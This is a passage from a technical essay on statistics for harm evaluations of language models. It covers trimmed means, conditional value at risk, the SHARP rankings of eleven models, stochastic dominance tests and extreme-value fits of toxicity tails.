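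In the three skewed comparisons, the untrimmed interval contains the true difference in means, but the trimmed interval is far from it. For the first pair, the trimmed interval is about a seventh as wide as the untrimmed one, but its centre is 0.63 below the true difference. Heavier trimming narrows the interval and moves it even further from the true difference, and with 20% trimming it runs from 0.22 to 0.24.

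The untrimmed interval for the first pair does not deserve much confidence either. Both distributions have infinite variance, so the usual formula does not guarantee coverage, and one simulated interval that contains the true value is weak evidence. Its width does at least reflect how uncertain the mean is. The trimmed interval is reasonable for comparing the middle 90% of each distribution, but it is too narrow even for that. With the winsorized variance, its margin would be 0.041 instead of 0.029. By direct calculation, the published interval covers the true trimmed difference about 83% of the time.

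Two further comparisons use Student's t distributions, which are symmetric about zero, so the true difference in trimmed means is zero. In the comparison of 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, the interval is 0.003 to 0.070 after 10% trimming and 0.022 to 0.067 after 20%, and both exclude zero. In the comparison of 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the 20% interval also excludes zero. With only two pairs of samples, these misses could be due to chance, but standard errors that are too small would also produce misses like these.

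For household incomes in Dakar, Senegal, in 1996, 10% trimming narrowed the interval for average income by 77%, but it also lowered the estimate by 30%, from 458,000 to 323,000 CFA francs.

### A bound for every score at once

Trimming a few outputs, instead of a fixed share, is a way to estimate the ordinary mean. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, extended the guarantee for one score to a whole family of scores. They rank and trim the outputs separately for each score, so an output that is extreme for privacy but ordinary for violence is dropped only from the privacy average. The outputs can be of any type, and the family can contain twelve ratings or infinitely many rules.

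Without contamination, they remove ⌈log(2/α)⌉ scores from each end, which is four at 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many scores the family contains. With probability at least 1 − α, the error for every *f* is then at most

$$C\left(8E_n+\nu_q\left(\frac{\log(3/\alpha)}{n}\right)^{1-1/q}+\nu_p\,\varepsilon^{1-1/p}\right)$$

where ε is the contaminated share and ν_p is now the largest value of that quantity for any score in the family. The exponents *q*, between 1 and 2, and *p*, at least 1, can take whichever values make the bound smallest. The last two terms are the sampling and contamination errors from the single-score theorem, for the most difficult score in the family. The size of the family affects only *E*_n, the expected size of the largest error that the ordinary sample means would make on uncontaminated data. Overlapping scores tend to have similar errors, so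 they add little to *E*_n.

The proof compares trimming with truncation, which caps every score at a fixed distance *M* from its true mean. Suppose that for every *f*, at most *t* of the clean outputs have scores more than *M* from the mean. Contamination can add at most ε*n* more. If the evaluator removes *k* = *t* + ⌊ε*n*⌋ scores from each end, all the remaining scores lie within *M* of the mean. The trimmed average therefore differs from the truncated average of the clean data in only a limited number of terms, none of them large, and the difference is at most 6*kM*/*n*. This bound holds for every *f* at once, so the proof can apply existing results about averages of bounded quantities.

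Earlier lower bounds for a single score imply that no method can improve the last two terms by more than a constant factor. For the term with *E*_n, this is known only in special cases such as normally distributed vectors. But the constant *C* is at least 384. For model A's severity score alone, with 1,000 prompts and no contamination, the bound is about 1,000 points, while the scale's maximum is 100. Reducing the bound to one point would take about a billion prompts. The theorem shows how the error depends on the number of scores, the tails and the contamination, but its bound is too large for an evaluator to use as error bars on a comparison.

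Oliveira and Resende also tested trimming in linear regression. When they replaced some outcomes with 10,000, trimmed regression did far better than ordinary least squares. In another setup, about 70% of the input values were zero, and the contamination turned some of the others into zeros. Ordinary least squares then did at least as well as the robust methods in most cases, because the robust methods treated the informative nonzero values as outliers. Many harm evaluations similarly produce mostly zeros and a few informative high scores.

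### Approximating the largest error

Simultaneous intervals narrow enough to be useful require approximating the distribution of the largest error instead of using an upper bound on it. For ordinary means, the normal approximation can fail when there are many scores with heavy tails. Kock and Preinerstorfer (2025), in *High-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for robust means*, describe a sharp boundary for this failure. If the scores have only *m* finite moments, the approximation can break down completely once the number of scores *d* grows faster than *n*^(*m*/2 − 1), where *n* is the number of prompts. With three moments and 1,000 prompts, this is about 32 scores.

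Resende's paper *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* shows that, when more than two moments are finite, the largest error among *d* trimmed means approaches the maximum of a Gaussian process, even if *d* grows almost exponentially with a small power of the sample size *n*. Without contamination, the theorem applies to means that drop the *k* = ⌈log(*nd*)⌉ scores at each end. Kock and Preinerstorfer criticised the first version because the amount of trimming depended on the number of finite moments, which evaluators don't know, and sometimes exceeded the sample size. Resende has since revised the proof, and both papers now allow the same growth in *d*. Kock and Preinerstorfer work mainly with winsorized means, and their result also covers intervals with different limits for different scores.

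Unlike in the uniform bound, the amount of trimming here grows with the number of scores, with awkward results for the running example. With 1,000 prompts, *k* is 7 for one score, 8 for two and 10 for twelve. Removing seven scores from each end leaves A with the higher estimate, 1.30 against 1.20, and removing eight reverses the order. An evaluator who added a second, unrelated rating could therefore reverse the comparison on the first. (Two-sided intervals count every score twice, so they reach eight with a single rating.)

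The published rules give very different estimates of the same ordinary means, as this table shows for twelve scores, 1,000 prompts and no contamination:

| Rule | Scores changed at each end | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kock and Preinerstorfer, recommended winsorizing | 0 | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| Resende, rule used in the experiments | 3 | 1.69 | 1.20 |
| Oliveira and Resende, 95% confidence | 4 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
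| Resende, Gaussian theorem | 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Resende, bootstrap theorem | 220 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

With 1,000 prompts, Kock and Preinerstorfer's recommended setting affects less than one score at each end, so their winsorized mean is the ordinary mean. The bootstrap theorem, by contrast, requires 22 times as much trimming as the Gaussian theorem and discards 44% of the outputs. The result is closer to a 22% trimmed mean than to an estimate of average harm, although the share discarded would be tiny in a very large test.

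To guard against this kind of distortion, Resende's theorems require, in effect, that the most extreme *k*/*n* of the distribution account for only a small part of the variance. For model A, the relevant quantity is 96, above the limit of 12, so the theorems do not apply. With the same proportions of scores and twelve such ratings, the Gaussian theorem would apply from about 9,400 prompts.

Even then, the guaranteed accuracy would be poor. For bounded scores, the main term in the error of the approximation is (log⁵(*nd*)/*n*)^(1/4), ignoring constants. For twelve scores and 1,000 prompts, this is 2.9, which is more than the largest possible difference between two probabilities, 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about five trillion prompts. In the accepted version of a 2024 preprint, Liu and Lopes point out that the rates in both papers are no faster than *n*^−1/4 however many moments the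 scores have. Their own method reaches almost *n*^−1/2, but according to Resende it requires scores with a bounded density, which rules out a severity scale with only a few distinct values.

For infinite families, Resende gives a version that replaces bracketing entropy with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can split into two groups in every possible way. The family of all thresholds has dimension 1, and for a test of 1,000 prompts the theorem requires trimming 166 scores from each end. If 166 or fewer outputs exceeded a threshold, the estimated share of outputs above it would be zero. The variance condition excludes such thresholds, but at 1,000 prompts it excludes all the others too. The untrimmed band of 4.3 percentage points is the better tool here because a yes-or-no score has no extreme values to trim.

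Simulation results are more favourable than the theorems. Resende tested bootstrap intervals for 1,000 and 5,000 scores at once, with samples of 200 and 1,000. Trimmed means gave the narrowest intervals while keeping high coverage, and winsorized means gave somewhat higher coverage with wider intervals. Ordinary means performed badly when the data contained outliers. But the clean data were symmetric in every scenario, so trimming could not change the quantity being estimated. The experiments therefore support trimming many symmetric scores, such as signed forecasting errors, more than they support trimming twelve harm ratings that are mostly zero.

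## Measuring the worst outputs with conditional value at risk

A 5% trimmed mean discards the ten outputs that make model A worrying. To compare models on those outputs, an evaluator needs a measure of the top of the distribution, and four are common. The exceedance rate is the share of outputs that score above a threshold the evaluator picks beforehand, such as 50. The maximum is the highest score in the sample. The 95% quantile is known in finance as value at risk (VaR). Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or tail value at risk, is the average of the worst scores, which at the 95% level means the worst 5%, or 50 outputs in a test of 1,000. For model A, these are ten scores of 100 and forty of 2, so its CVaR is 21.6.

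| Measure | A | B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs above 50 | 1% | 0% | How far above 50 they score |
| Maximum | 100 | 2 | How often such outputs occur |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 2 | How severe the worst 5% are |
| 95% CVaR | 21.6 | 2 | The bulk, and the spread of scores within the tail |

If A's ten severe outputs had scored 60 instead of 100, its exceedance rate would still be 1%. Another problem with the maximum is that it rises with the size of the test. A model that fails once in 10,000 outputs will fail at least once in about 10% of tests with 1,000 prompts and 63% of tests with 10,000, so maxima from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

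The quantile does not reflect the difference between A and B. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) also object in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the VaR of a sum can exceed the sum of the VaRs. Suppose a privacy rating is 100 on 4% of outputs and 0 otherwise, and a violence rating is 100 on a different 4% and 0 otherwise. The 95% quantile of each rating is 0, but the quantile of their total is 100. The CVaR of a sum never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs. In this example, it is 80 for each rating and 100 for the total.

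CVaR can also hide differences in how scores are distributed within the tail. Fifty outputs scoring 21.6 each would give the same CVaR as A's ten scores of 100 and forty of 2, so it helps to report the exceedance rate as well.

### Tied scores

Writers define CVaR in several ways that agree for continuous scores but can differ widely for tied ones. Abhishek and colleagues average the scores at or above the 95% quantile. A's quantile is 2, and half of its outputs score 2 or more, so this formula would give 3.96. Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view*, start from the scores strictly above the quantile, which would give 100 for A and no value at all for B. They then estimate a different quantity, the integral of the quantile function, because it exists for every distribution with a finite mean:

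$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q(u)\,du$$

This definition gives 21.6. Here α is the level, and at α = 0.95 the definition counts only enough of the tied scores to fill the worst 5%. Acerbi and Tasche proved that it changes continuously with the level, while the "at or above" version can jump. For A, that version jumps from 3.96 at the 99% level to 100 just above it.

### The mean as bulk plus tail

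The trimmed mean and CVaR both sort the scores and take a weighted average of them. With 1,000 outputs, the weights are:

| Rank, from lowest score to highest | Ordinary mean | 5% trimmed mean | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 to 950 | 1/1,000 | 1/900 | 0 |
| 951 to 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 | 1/50 |

No output counts towards both the trimmed mean and CVaR, and only the 50 lowest-scoring outputs count towards neither. If the evaluator trims only the top 5%, every output counts towards exactly one of the two measures.

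This gives an exact identity. The ordinary mean is the integral of *Q* from 0 to 1. Splitting the integral at 0.95, and writing *L* for the average of the lower 95% of scores, we get

$$\mu=\int_0^{0.95}Q(u)\,du+\int_{0.95}^{1}Q(u)\,du=0.95\,L+0.05\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$$

The first integral is 0.95*L* because *L* is that integral divided by 0.95, and the second follows in the same way from the definition of CVaR. For the running example:

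| Part of the mean | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk: 0.95 × average of the lower 95% | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| Tail: 0.05 × 95% CVaR | 1.08 | 0.10 | +0.98 |
| Ordinary mean | 1.98 | 1.20 | +0.78 |

A is better in the bulk by 0.20 and worse in the tail by 0.98. The bulk difference is about 4.5 standard errors from zero and the tail difference about 3.2. Their sum, the difference in means, is only 2.5 standard errors from zero because A's advantage in the bulk offsets part of its disadvantage in the tail.

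CVaR is a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the quantiles where the weight never decreases as the scores become more severe. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that equal weights give the mean, and that putting the weight on the upper quantiles gives measures such as CVaR. The trimmed mean is not a spectral risk measure, because it gives the worst outputs zero weight.

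### The standard error of CVaR

To estimate CVaR from a sample, find the sample quantile *q̂* and add the average excess over it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives the formula as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\hat q+\frac{1}{n(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-\hat q)_+$$

where (*x*)₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. In A's sample, *q̂* is 2 and ten scores exceed it by 98, so the estimate is 2 + 980/50 = 21.6.

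The standard error comes from the spread of these excesses over all *n* outputs, including the zeros:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\mathrm{sd}\big((X-\hat q)_+\big)}{(1-\alpha)\sqrt n}$$

For A, the excesses have a standard deviation of 9.75, so the standard error of its CVaR is 9.75/(0.05 × 31.6), or about 6.2, compared with 0.313 for its ordinary mean. Reducing the CVaR's standard error to 2 would take about 9,500 prompts.

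It is tempting to treat the 50 worst scores as an ordinary sample and divide their standard deviation by √50. This makes the same mistake as an ordinary t-test on trimmed data, because it ignores the uncertainty in the cut-off. Rearranging the formula above shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s_{\text{tail}}^2+\alpha\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha-\hat q)^2}{n(1-\alpha)}$$

The shortcut keeps only *s*²_tail, the variance among the tail scores. For A it gives a standard error of 5.6 instead of 6.2. If scores beyond the cut-off followed an exponential distribution, the shortcut's standard error would be only 72% of the true one.

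Brazauskas and colleagues proved that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if the scores have finite variance and the distribution has no jump at the quantile. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, weakened the conditions on the distribution's shape near the quantile. They showed that the error in CVaR is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* even where the sample quantile converges slowly and is not close to normal. They still require the distribution to be continuous and strictly increasing at the cut-off. A does not meet this condition because 49% of its outputs score exactly 2. The result still holds for A at the 95% level because the sample quantile is 2 in practically every sample, and the estimate is then 2 plus an average of independent excesses.

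The choice of level can bias the estimate, however. At the 99% level, the cut-off falls exactly at A's jump from 2 to 100. If A's true rate of severe outputs is 1%, its true 99% CVaR is 100. A sample of 1,000 prompts gives 100 if it contains ten or more severe outputs and less if it contains fewer, so the estimate is about 12 points too low on average.

Even at the 95% level, the normal approximation is doubtful because A's estimate depends on a small count. With *K* severe outputs, the estimated CVaR is 2 + 1.96*K*, so one more severe output adds almost two points. The distribution of *K* over repeated samples has a longer upper tail. The normal interval for A's CVaR runs from 9.5 to 33.7. Converting the Wilson interval for the share of severe outputs gives 12.7 to 37.9, which is higher at both ends. This conversion works only because all ten severe outputs scored 100. In their *Summary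 of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), the actuaries John Manistre and Geoffrey Hancock warn that no general set of formulas for this purpose is guaranteed to work in every case.

The problem is most extreme for B. None of its scores exceeds 2, so the formula gives a CVaR of 2 with a standard error of zero. But if slightly under 0.3% of B's outputs truly scored 100, a test of 1,000 prompts would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, and B's true CVaR would be 7.9.

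Exact confidence limits for the two rates avoid the normal approximation. At 97.5% confidence for each model, A's rate of severe outputs is at least 0.48%, so its CVaR is at least 11.4. At most 0.37% of B's outputs score above 2, so even if all of those scored 100, its CVaR would be at most 9.2. This means 1,000 prompts per model are enough to show at 95% confidence that A's tail is worse. They were not enough to show that A's ordinary mean is worse, because A's typical outputs are better than B's, which narrows the difference between the means.

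### The paired bootstrap

A paired bootstrap can give an interval for the difference between two models' CVaRs. It resamples whole prompts, keeping both models' scores for each prompt together. For each resample, the evaluator recalculates both cut-offs and both CVaRs, then takes the middle 95% of the differences across resamples as the interval.

In the running example, the interval is 7.8 to 33.3. Pairing makes no difference here because B's tail scores are all the same. Pairing matters when the same prompts lead to severe outputs from both models. Suppose model C resembles A but gives severe answers to five more prompts, fifteen in all. Its CVaR is 9.8 points higher than A's. The standard error of this difference is 9.7 if the two samples are treated as independent, but 4.4 with pairing, because the ten shared failures cancel out.

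Bootstrap resamples can only contain kinds of failure that are already in the sample, though. In the comparison of A with C, no resample can contain a prompt on which only A fails, so the 95% interval (about 2 to 20) excludes zero, although an exact test on the five prompts where the models differ gives a p-value of 0.06. For B alone, every resample gives a CVaR of exactly 2. Extrapolating beyond the observed scores requires fitting a distribution to the tail.

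### SHARP: CVaR for eleven models

*SHARP*, the study of social harm by Abhishek and colleagues, uses CVaR as its main measure of safety. They calculated the 95% CVaR of each model's log-risk over 901 prompts, so each figure is an average over the worst 45 or so prompts. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples.

| Model | Mean log-risk | 95% CVaR | 95% interval for CVaR |
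|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
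| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The paired interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs of models. Abhishek and colleagues did not correct this count for multiple comparisons, and a corrected count would probably be lower. They sensibly recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking them from first to last.

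They also suggest that an evaluator may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable, which goes too far. The interval for the difference between the two Llama models runs from −1.36 to 2.44, so the data are compatible with a gap larger than the one between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a better criterion, counting two models as equivalent in the tail only if the whole bootstrap interval for the difference in their 90% CVaRs lies within a tolerance set in advance.

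*SHARP* argues that averages hide large differences in the tail, but its own figures give this little support. The rankings by mean and by CVaR differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are adjacent in both. Claude's mean is lower by 0.014, which the identity splits into an advantage of 0.028 in the bulk and a disadvantage of 0.014 in the tail. The pattern is the same as in the running example, but the differences are tiny.

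The paper presents a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, as a "decision flip", in which two models with nearly equal means change order under CVaR. But its table ranks them seventh and eighth on both measures. DeepSeek-Chat's CVaR is 0.45 higher, with an interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the test does not establish a difference in the tail.

The results also don't support the abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Every pair whose CVaRs differ by more than a factor of two also has means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. Across all eleven models, the means vary 14-fold and the CVaRs fivefold. Ranking these models by the mean alone would have given almost the same order as ranking them by CVaR. CVaR can still be useful, since the two measures may disagree on other models.

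### How judges and the logarithm shape the tail

To check how much the ranking depends on the judges, Abhishek and colleagues removed one judge at a time. Removing GPT-5.1 did not change the ranking by CVaR. Removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the order of three of the 55 pairs, giving a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking. These small changes are reassuring, since 11 pairs were too close to separate anyway. But the check cannot detect errors that all three judges share, and the study has no human ratings to compare the judges with.

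Individual scores are more fragile than the ranking. For each dimension of harm, *SHARP* combines the three judges' scores *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, each between 0 and 1, as

$$h=0.2\,\log\!\left(\frac{e^{x_1/0.2}+e^{x_2/0.2}+e^{x_3/0.2}}{3}\right)$$

This formula gives extra weight to the highest score. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the result is 0.78, compared with an average of 0.33. The extra weight is meant to preserve a warning that only one judge raises, but it also allows one judge's mistake to put a harmless answer in the tail.

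The logarithm magnifies small disagreements near the top of the scale. When all three judges give the maximum on a dimension, lowering one of the scores to 0.89, equivalent to nine on a ten-point scale, cuts the log-risk from 13.8 to 3.5. With about 45 prompts in the tail, that change lowers the model's CVaR by 0.23, nearly as much as the gap between DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large. The bias score reaches its maximum especially easily because the formula multiplies a base score by up to 1.5 and caps the result at 1.

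On a bounded scale, the models look much closer together. *SHARP* also reports the CVaR of the combined harm score before taking the logarithm, which is 0.965 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.998 for Llama 3.1 405B. Abhishek and colleagues treat this crowding near 1 as a reason to use the logarithm. The logarithm spreads the models out, but the size of the gaps then depends on how much worse the analyst considers 0.998 than 0.965. The paper also takes each prompt's score on its worst dimension and calculates the CVaR of those scores. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b has a slightly worse tail than DeepSeek-Chat, 0.864 against 0.856, so the pair the paper highlights changes order in the opposite direction. Zhou found a related effect in toxicity probabilities, where a logit transformation made an apparently heavy tail look light.

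### Comparing every tail level at once

A comparison at the 95% level might come out differently at 90% or 99%. In *SHARP*, changing the level to 90% or 97.5% reversed the order of one pair of models each time. Stochastic dominance avoids the need to choose a level by comparing whole distributions.

For harm scores, model B has first-order dominance over model A if B's quantile is no higher than A's at every level. In the running example, neither model dominates in this sense, because B's quantile is higher between the 40% and 50% levels (2 versus 0) and A's is higher above the 99% level (100 versus 2).

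Second-order dominance requires only that B's CVaR be no higher than A's at every level, from 0%, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, up to the most extreme scores. B meets this condition:

| Level | Share of outputs averaged | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All | 1.98 | 1.20 |
| 50% | Worst half | 3.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | Worst 10% | 11.8 | 2.00 |
| 95% | Worst 5% | 21.6 | 2.00 |
| 99% | Worst 1% | 100 | 2.00 |

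B therefore also does better on every spectral risk measure, because each one is an average of CVaRs at different levels. More generally, B is the better choice for anyone who counts each extra point of severity at least as heavily as the point before it. Someone who caps scores at 10 gives no weight to points above 10, so they can still prefer A.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) appears to be the first paper to compare language models by second-order dominance. Researchers had already used first-order tests to compare neural networks.

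Exact dominance is a brittle condition. With only two severe outputs, A's mean would be 1.196, just below B's 1.20, and B would no longer dominate, even though its CVaR would be far lower at the extreme levels. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how badly the condition fails. Let *G*(*s*) be the share *s* times the average of the worst share *s* of a model's scores. The violation ratio for the claim that B dominates A is

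$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_0^1\big(G_B(s)-G_A(s)\big)_+^2\,ds}{\int_0^1\big(G_B(s)-G_A(s)\big)^2\,ds}$$

The ratio is 0 if B dominates A and 1 if A dominates B. If A produced two severe outputs, it would be about 0.0003, so B would very nearly dominate. To rank several models, Nitsure and colleagues average each model's ratios against all the others. With two models, this means preferring the one whose ratio is below one half.

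They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap and apply a Bonferroni correction across pairs. Their large-sample theorem assumes bounded scores with a smooth density, which excludes a coarse severity scale like the one in the running example. Brazauskas and colleagues showed that when scores are unbounded, the sample CVaR need not converge at all levels simultaneously, because at the most extreme levels it is the highest score in the sample. Multiplying CVaR by the share of outputs it averages, as in *G*(*s*), solves this problem whenever the mean is finite.

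### What the dominance tests found

Nitsure and colleagues ranked twelve models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of quality. Flan-T5 ranked close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard method that counts how often one model beats another. Win rates don't measure the size of a defeat, so a model can win often and still have very bad failures.

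Nitsure and colleagues combined the eight measures by replacing each score with its percentile among the scores of all models, then taking a weighted geometric mean. Percentiles put different measures on a common scale but discard severity. In the running example, A's ten worst outputs would have the same percentile whether they scored 3 or 100. Applying the method to that one score would give a violation ratio of about 0.02 for the claim that A dominates B, so A would rank as the safer model. For harm scores, it is better to run the test on each original score and then combine the rankings, as Nitsure and colleagues also did.

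The toxicity experiment used both approaches on five models, with about 20,000 prompts and ten completions per prompt. MPT-30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most. The first-order and second-order tests gave identical rankings on the combined set of prompts, so paying extra attention to the tail does not seem to have changed the outcome in this experiment.

The choice of scale may have contributed to that agreement. Nitsure and colleagues scored each completion as −log *p*, where *p* is its estimated probability of being toxic and higher scores are better. Moving from *p* = 0.001 to 0.01 changes this score more than three times as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. The scale therefore compresses the harmful end, which *SHARP*'s logarithm stretches. First-order dominance is the same on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, but second-order dominance and CVaR comparisons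 can change with the spacing, so an evaluator has to justify the spacing as well as the order.

More recently, Chittepu and colleagues applied stochastic dominance to training rather than evaluation. Earlier methods trained a model to be helpful while keeping its average harm below a limit. Their method, RAD, instead compares the model's whole distribution of harm scores with a reference model's. They report that RAD produced less harmful answers than an average-based method, including on a benchmark outside the training data, with competitive helpfulness.

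However, the constraint in RAD is weaker than dominance. It adds up the quantile gaps where the new model is better than the reference and requires the total to reach a minimum, but it does not subtract the gaps where the new model is worse. If B were the reference and A the new model, A's extra zeros would give a total of 0.2, and its ten scores of 100 would not reduce that total. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the total alone does not certify dominance. They also offer a version that weights the upper quantiles more heavily. If all the weight were on the worst 5%, A's extra zeros would add nothing to the total, and A would fail any positive minimum.

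## Estimating outcomes more severe or rarer than those observed

CVaR averages the worst outputs in a sample, so it contains no information about failures the sample missed. When an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). Model B produced no severe outputs in 1,000 prompts, for example, so the upper limit on its true rate of severe outputs is about 0.3%.

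A limit of 0.3% is loose for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day, and ruling it out by testing alone would take three million outputs without a failure. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extrapolates from the highest scores in a smaller test to scores beyond them. Newer sampling methods estimate the probability of a specified failure by oversampling outputs where it is likely, then correcting for the oversampling.

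### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

The peaks-over-threshold method uses only the exceedances, which are the scores above a high threshold *u*. In the 1970s Pickands, and separately Balkema and de Haan, proved that for nearly all common distributions the excesses over *u* approach a single family of curves as *u* rises. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

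The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the tail index ξ sets how slowly large excesses become rare. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off as a power of *y*. For example, a tail that falls off like *x*^−1.5 has ξ = 2/3. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 1/2, and the mean is infinite once it reaches 1. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. When ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit at *u* − σ/ξ.

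To get CVaR from the fitted curve, let *s* be the share of outputs above *u* divided by 1 − α, the share that CVaR averages. Solving for the score that a share 1 − α of outputs exceed gives the quantile

$$q_\alpha=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^{\xi}-1\right)$$

Excesses over this higher cut-off again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ*s*^ξ. Their average is σ*s*^ξ/(1 − ξ). Adding it to the quantile gives the formula that Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, take as their starting point:

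$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right)$$

The formula is valid for ξ below 1. At ξ = 0 it becomes *u* + σ(1 + log *s*), which matches the exponential case in *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk* (2023). *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that ξ and σ do not depend on α, so one fit can be used for every level beyond the threshold.

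Suppose that an error score with no upper limit exceeds 10 on 5% of outputs, and that σ is 5:

| Tail index ξ | 95% CVaR | 99% CVaR | 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| 0 | 15 | 23 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 30 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 45 | 141 |

The tail index makes little difference at the 95% level but a sixfold difference at 99.9%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the sample's own 99.9% CVaR is simply its highest score, which makes extrapolation attractive, but the test would contain only 50 exceedances. The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√*m* for *m* exceedances, or 0.14 here if the tail is exponential. The 95% interval for ξ would then run from −0.28 to 0.28. With σ held at 5, the ends of that interval correspond to 99.9% CVaRs of about 23 and 66.

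A higher threshold leaves fewer scores to fit, but with a lower one the generalized Pareto curve may not fit the scores above it well, which biases the estimate. Troop and Godin's group derived a correction for this bias in heavy-tailed data, and it let them use a much lower threshold in their simulations. Evaluators also commonly plot the estimate of ξ against the threshold and look for a range where it stays steady.

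The method does not suit the running example. A's only scores above 2 are ten identical scores of 100, so we cannot use them to estimate how quickly the probability falls as severity rises, and B has no scores above 2. Any fitted curve with ξ at or above zero would also assign some probability to scores above 100, which are impossible on this scale.

### How many exceedances a comparison needs

The standard error of ξ determines how large a test must be to tell two models' tail indices apart. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δξ, Zhou gives the number of exceedances per model as

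$$m\ge\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2}$$

When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ requires about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold is the 95% quantile. Halving the difference quadruples both numbers. With 1,000 prompts per model, the test can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.56, which is more than the gap between an exponential tail and one with infinite variance.

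Zhou used this formula to plan a test of whether the tail index can separate models that the mean and CVaR cannot. Four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection. A classifier called Detoxify gave every completion a toxicity probability. Zhou set the rules in advance:

- the two models had to be equivalent in mean and in 90% CVaR;
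- each model needed at least 500 exceedances;
- the generalized Pareto curve had to fit both models;
- each tail index had to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentage points either way.

A pair that met these conditions counted as different if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

### Three differences that disappeared

A pilot with 2,000 prompts compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version of itself that received slightly noisy inputs. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the curve fit both sets of scores well. But each estimate came from only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

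The large tail indices resulted from the classifier's bounded scale. At the 95% threshold, the estimates for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. An index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a probability. Mean scores were below 0.01, so a score could be a hundred times the mean and still be below the ceiling of 1, and this wide spread resembled a heavy tail. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold from 95% to 99% changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of the remaining scores were just below the ceiling.

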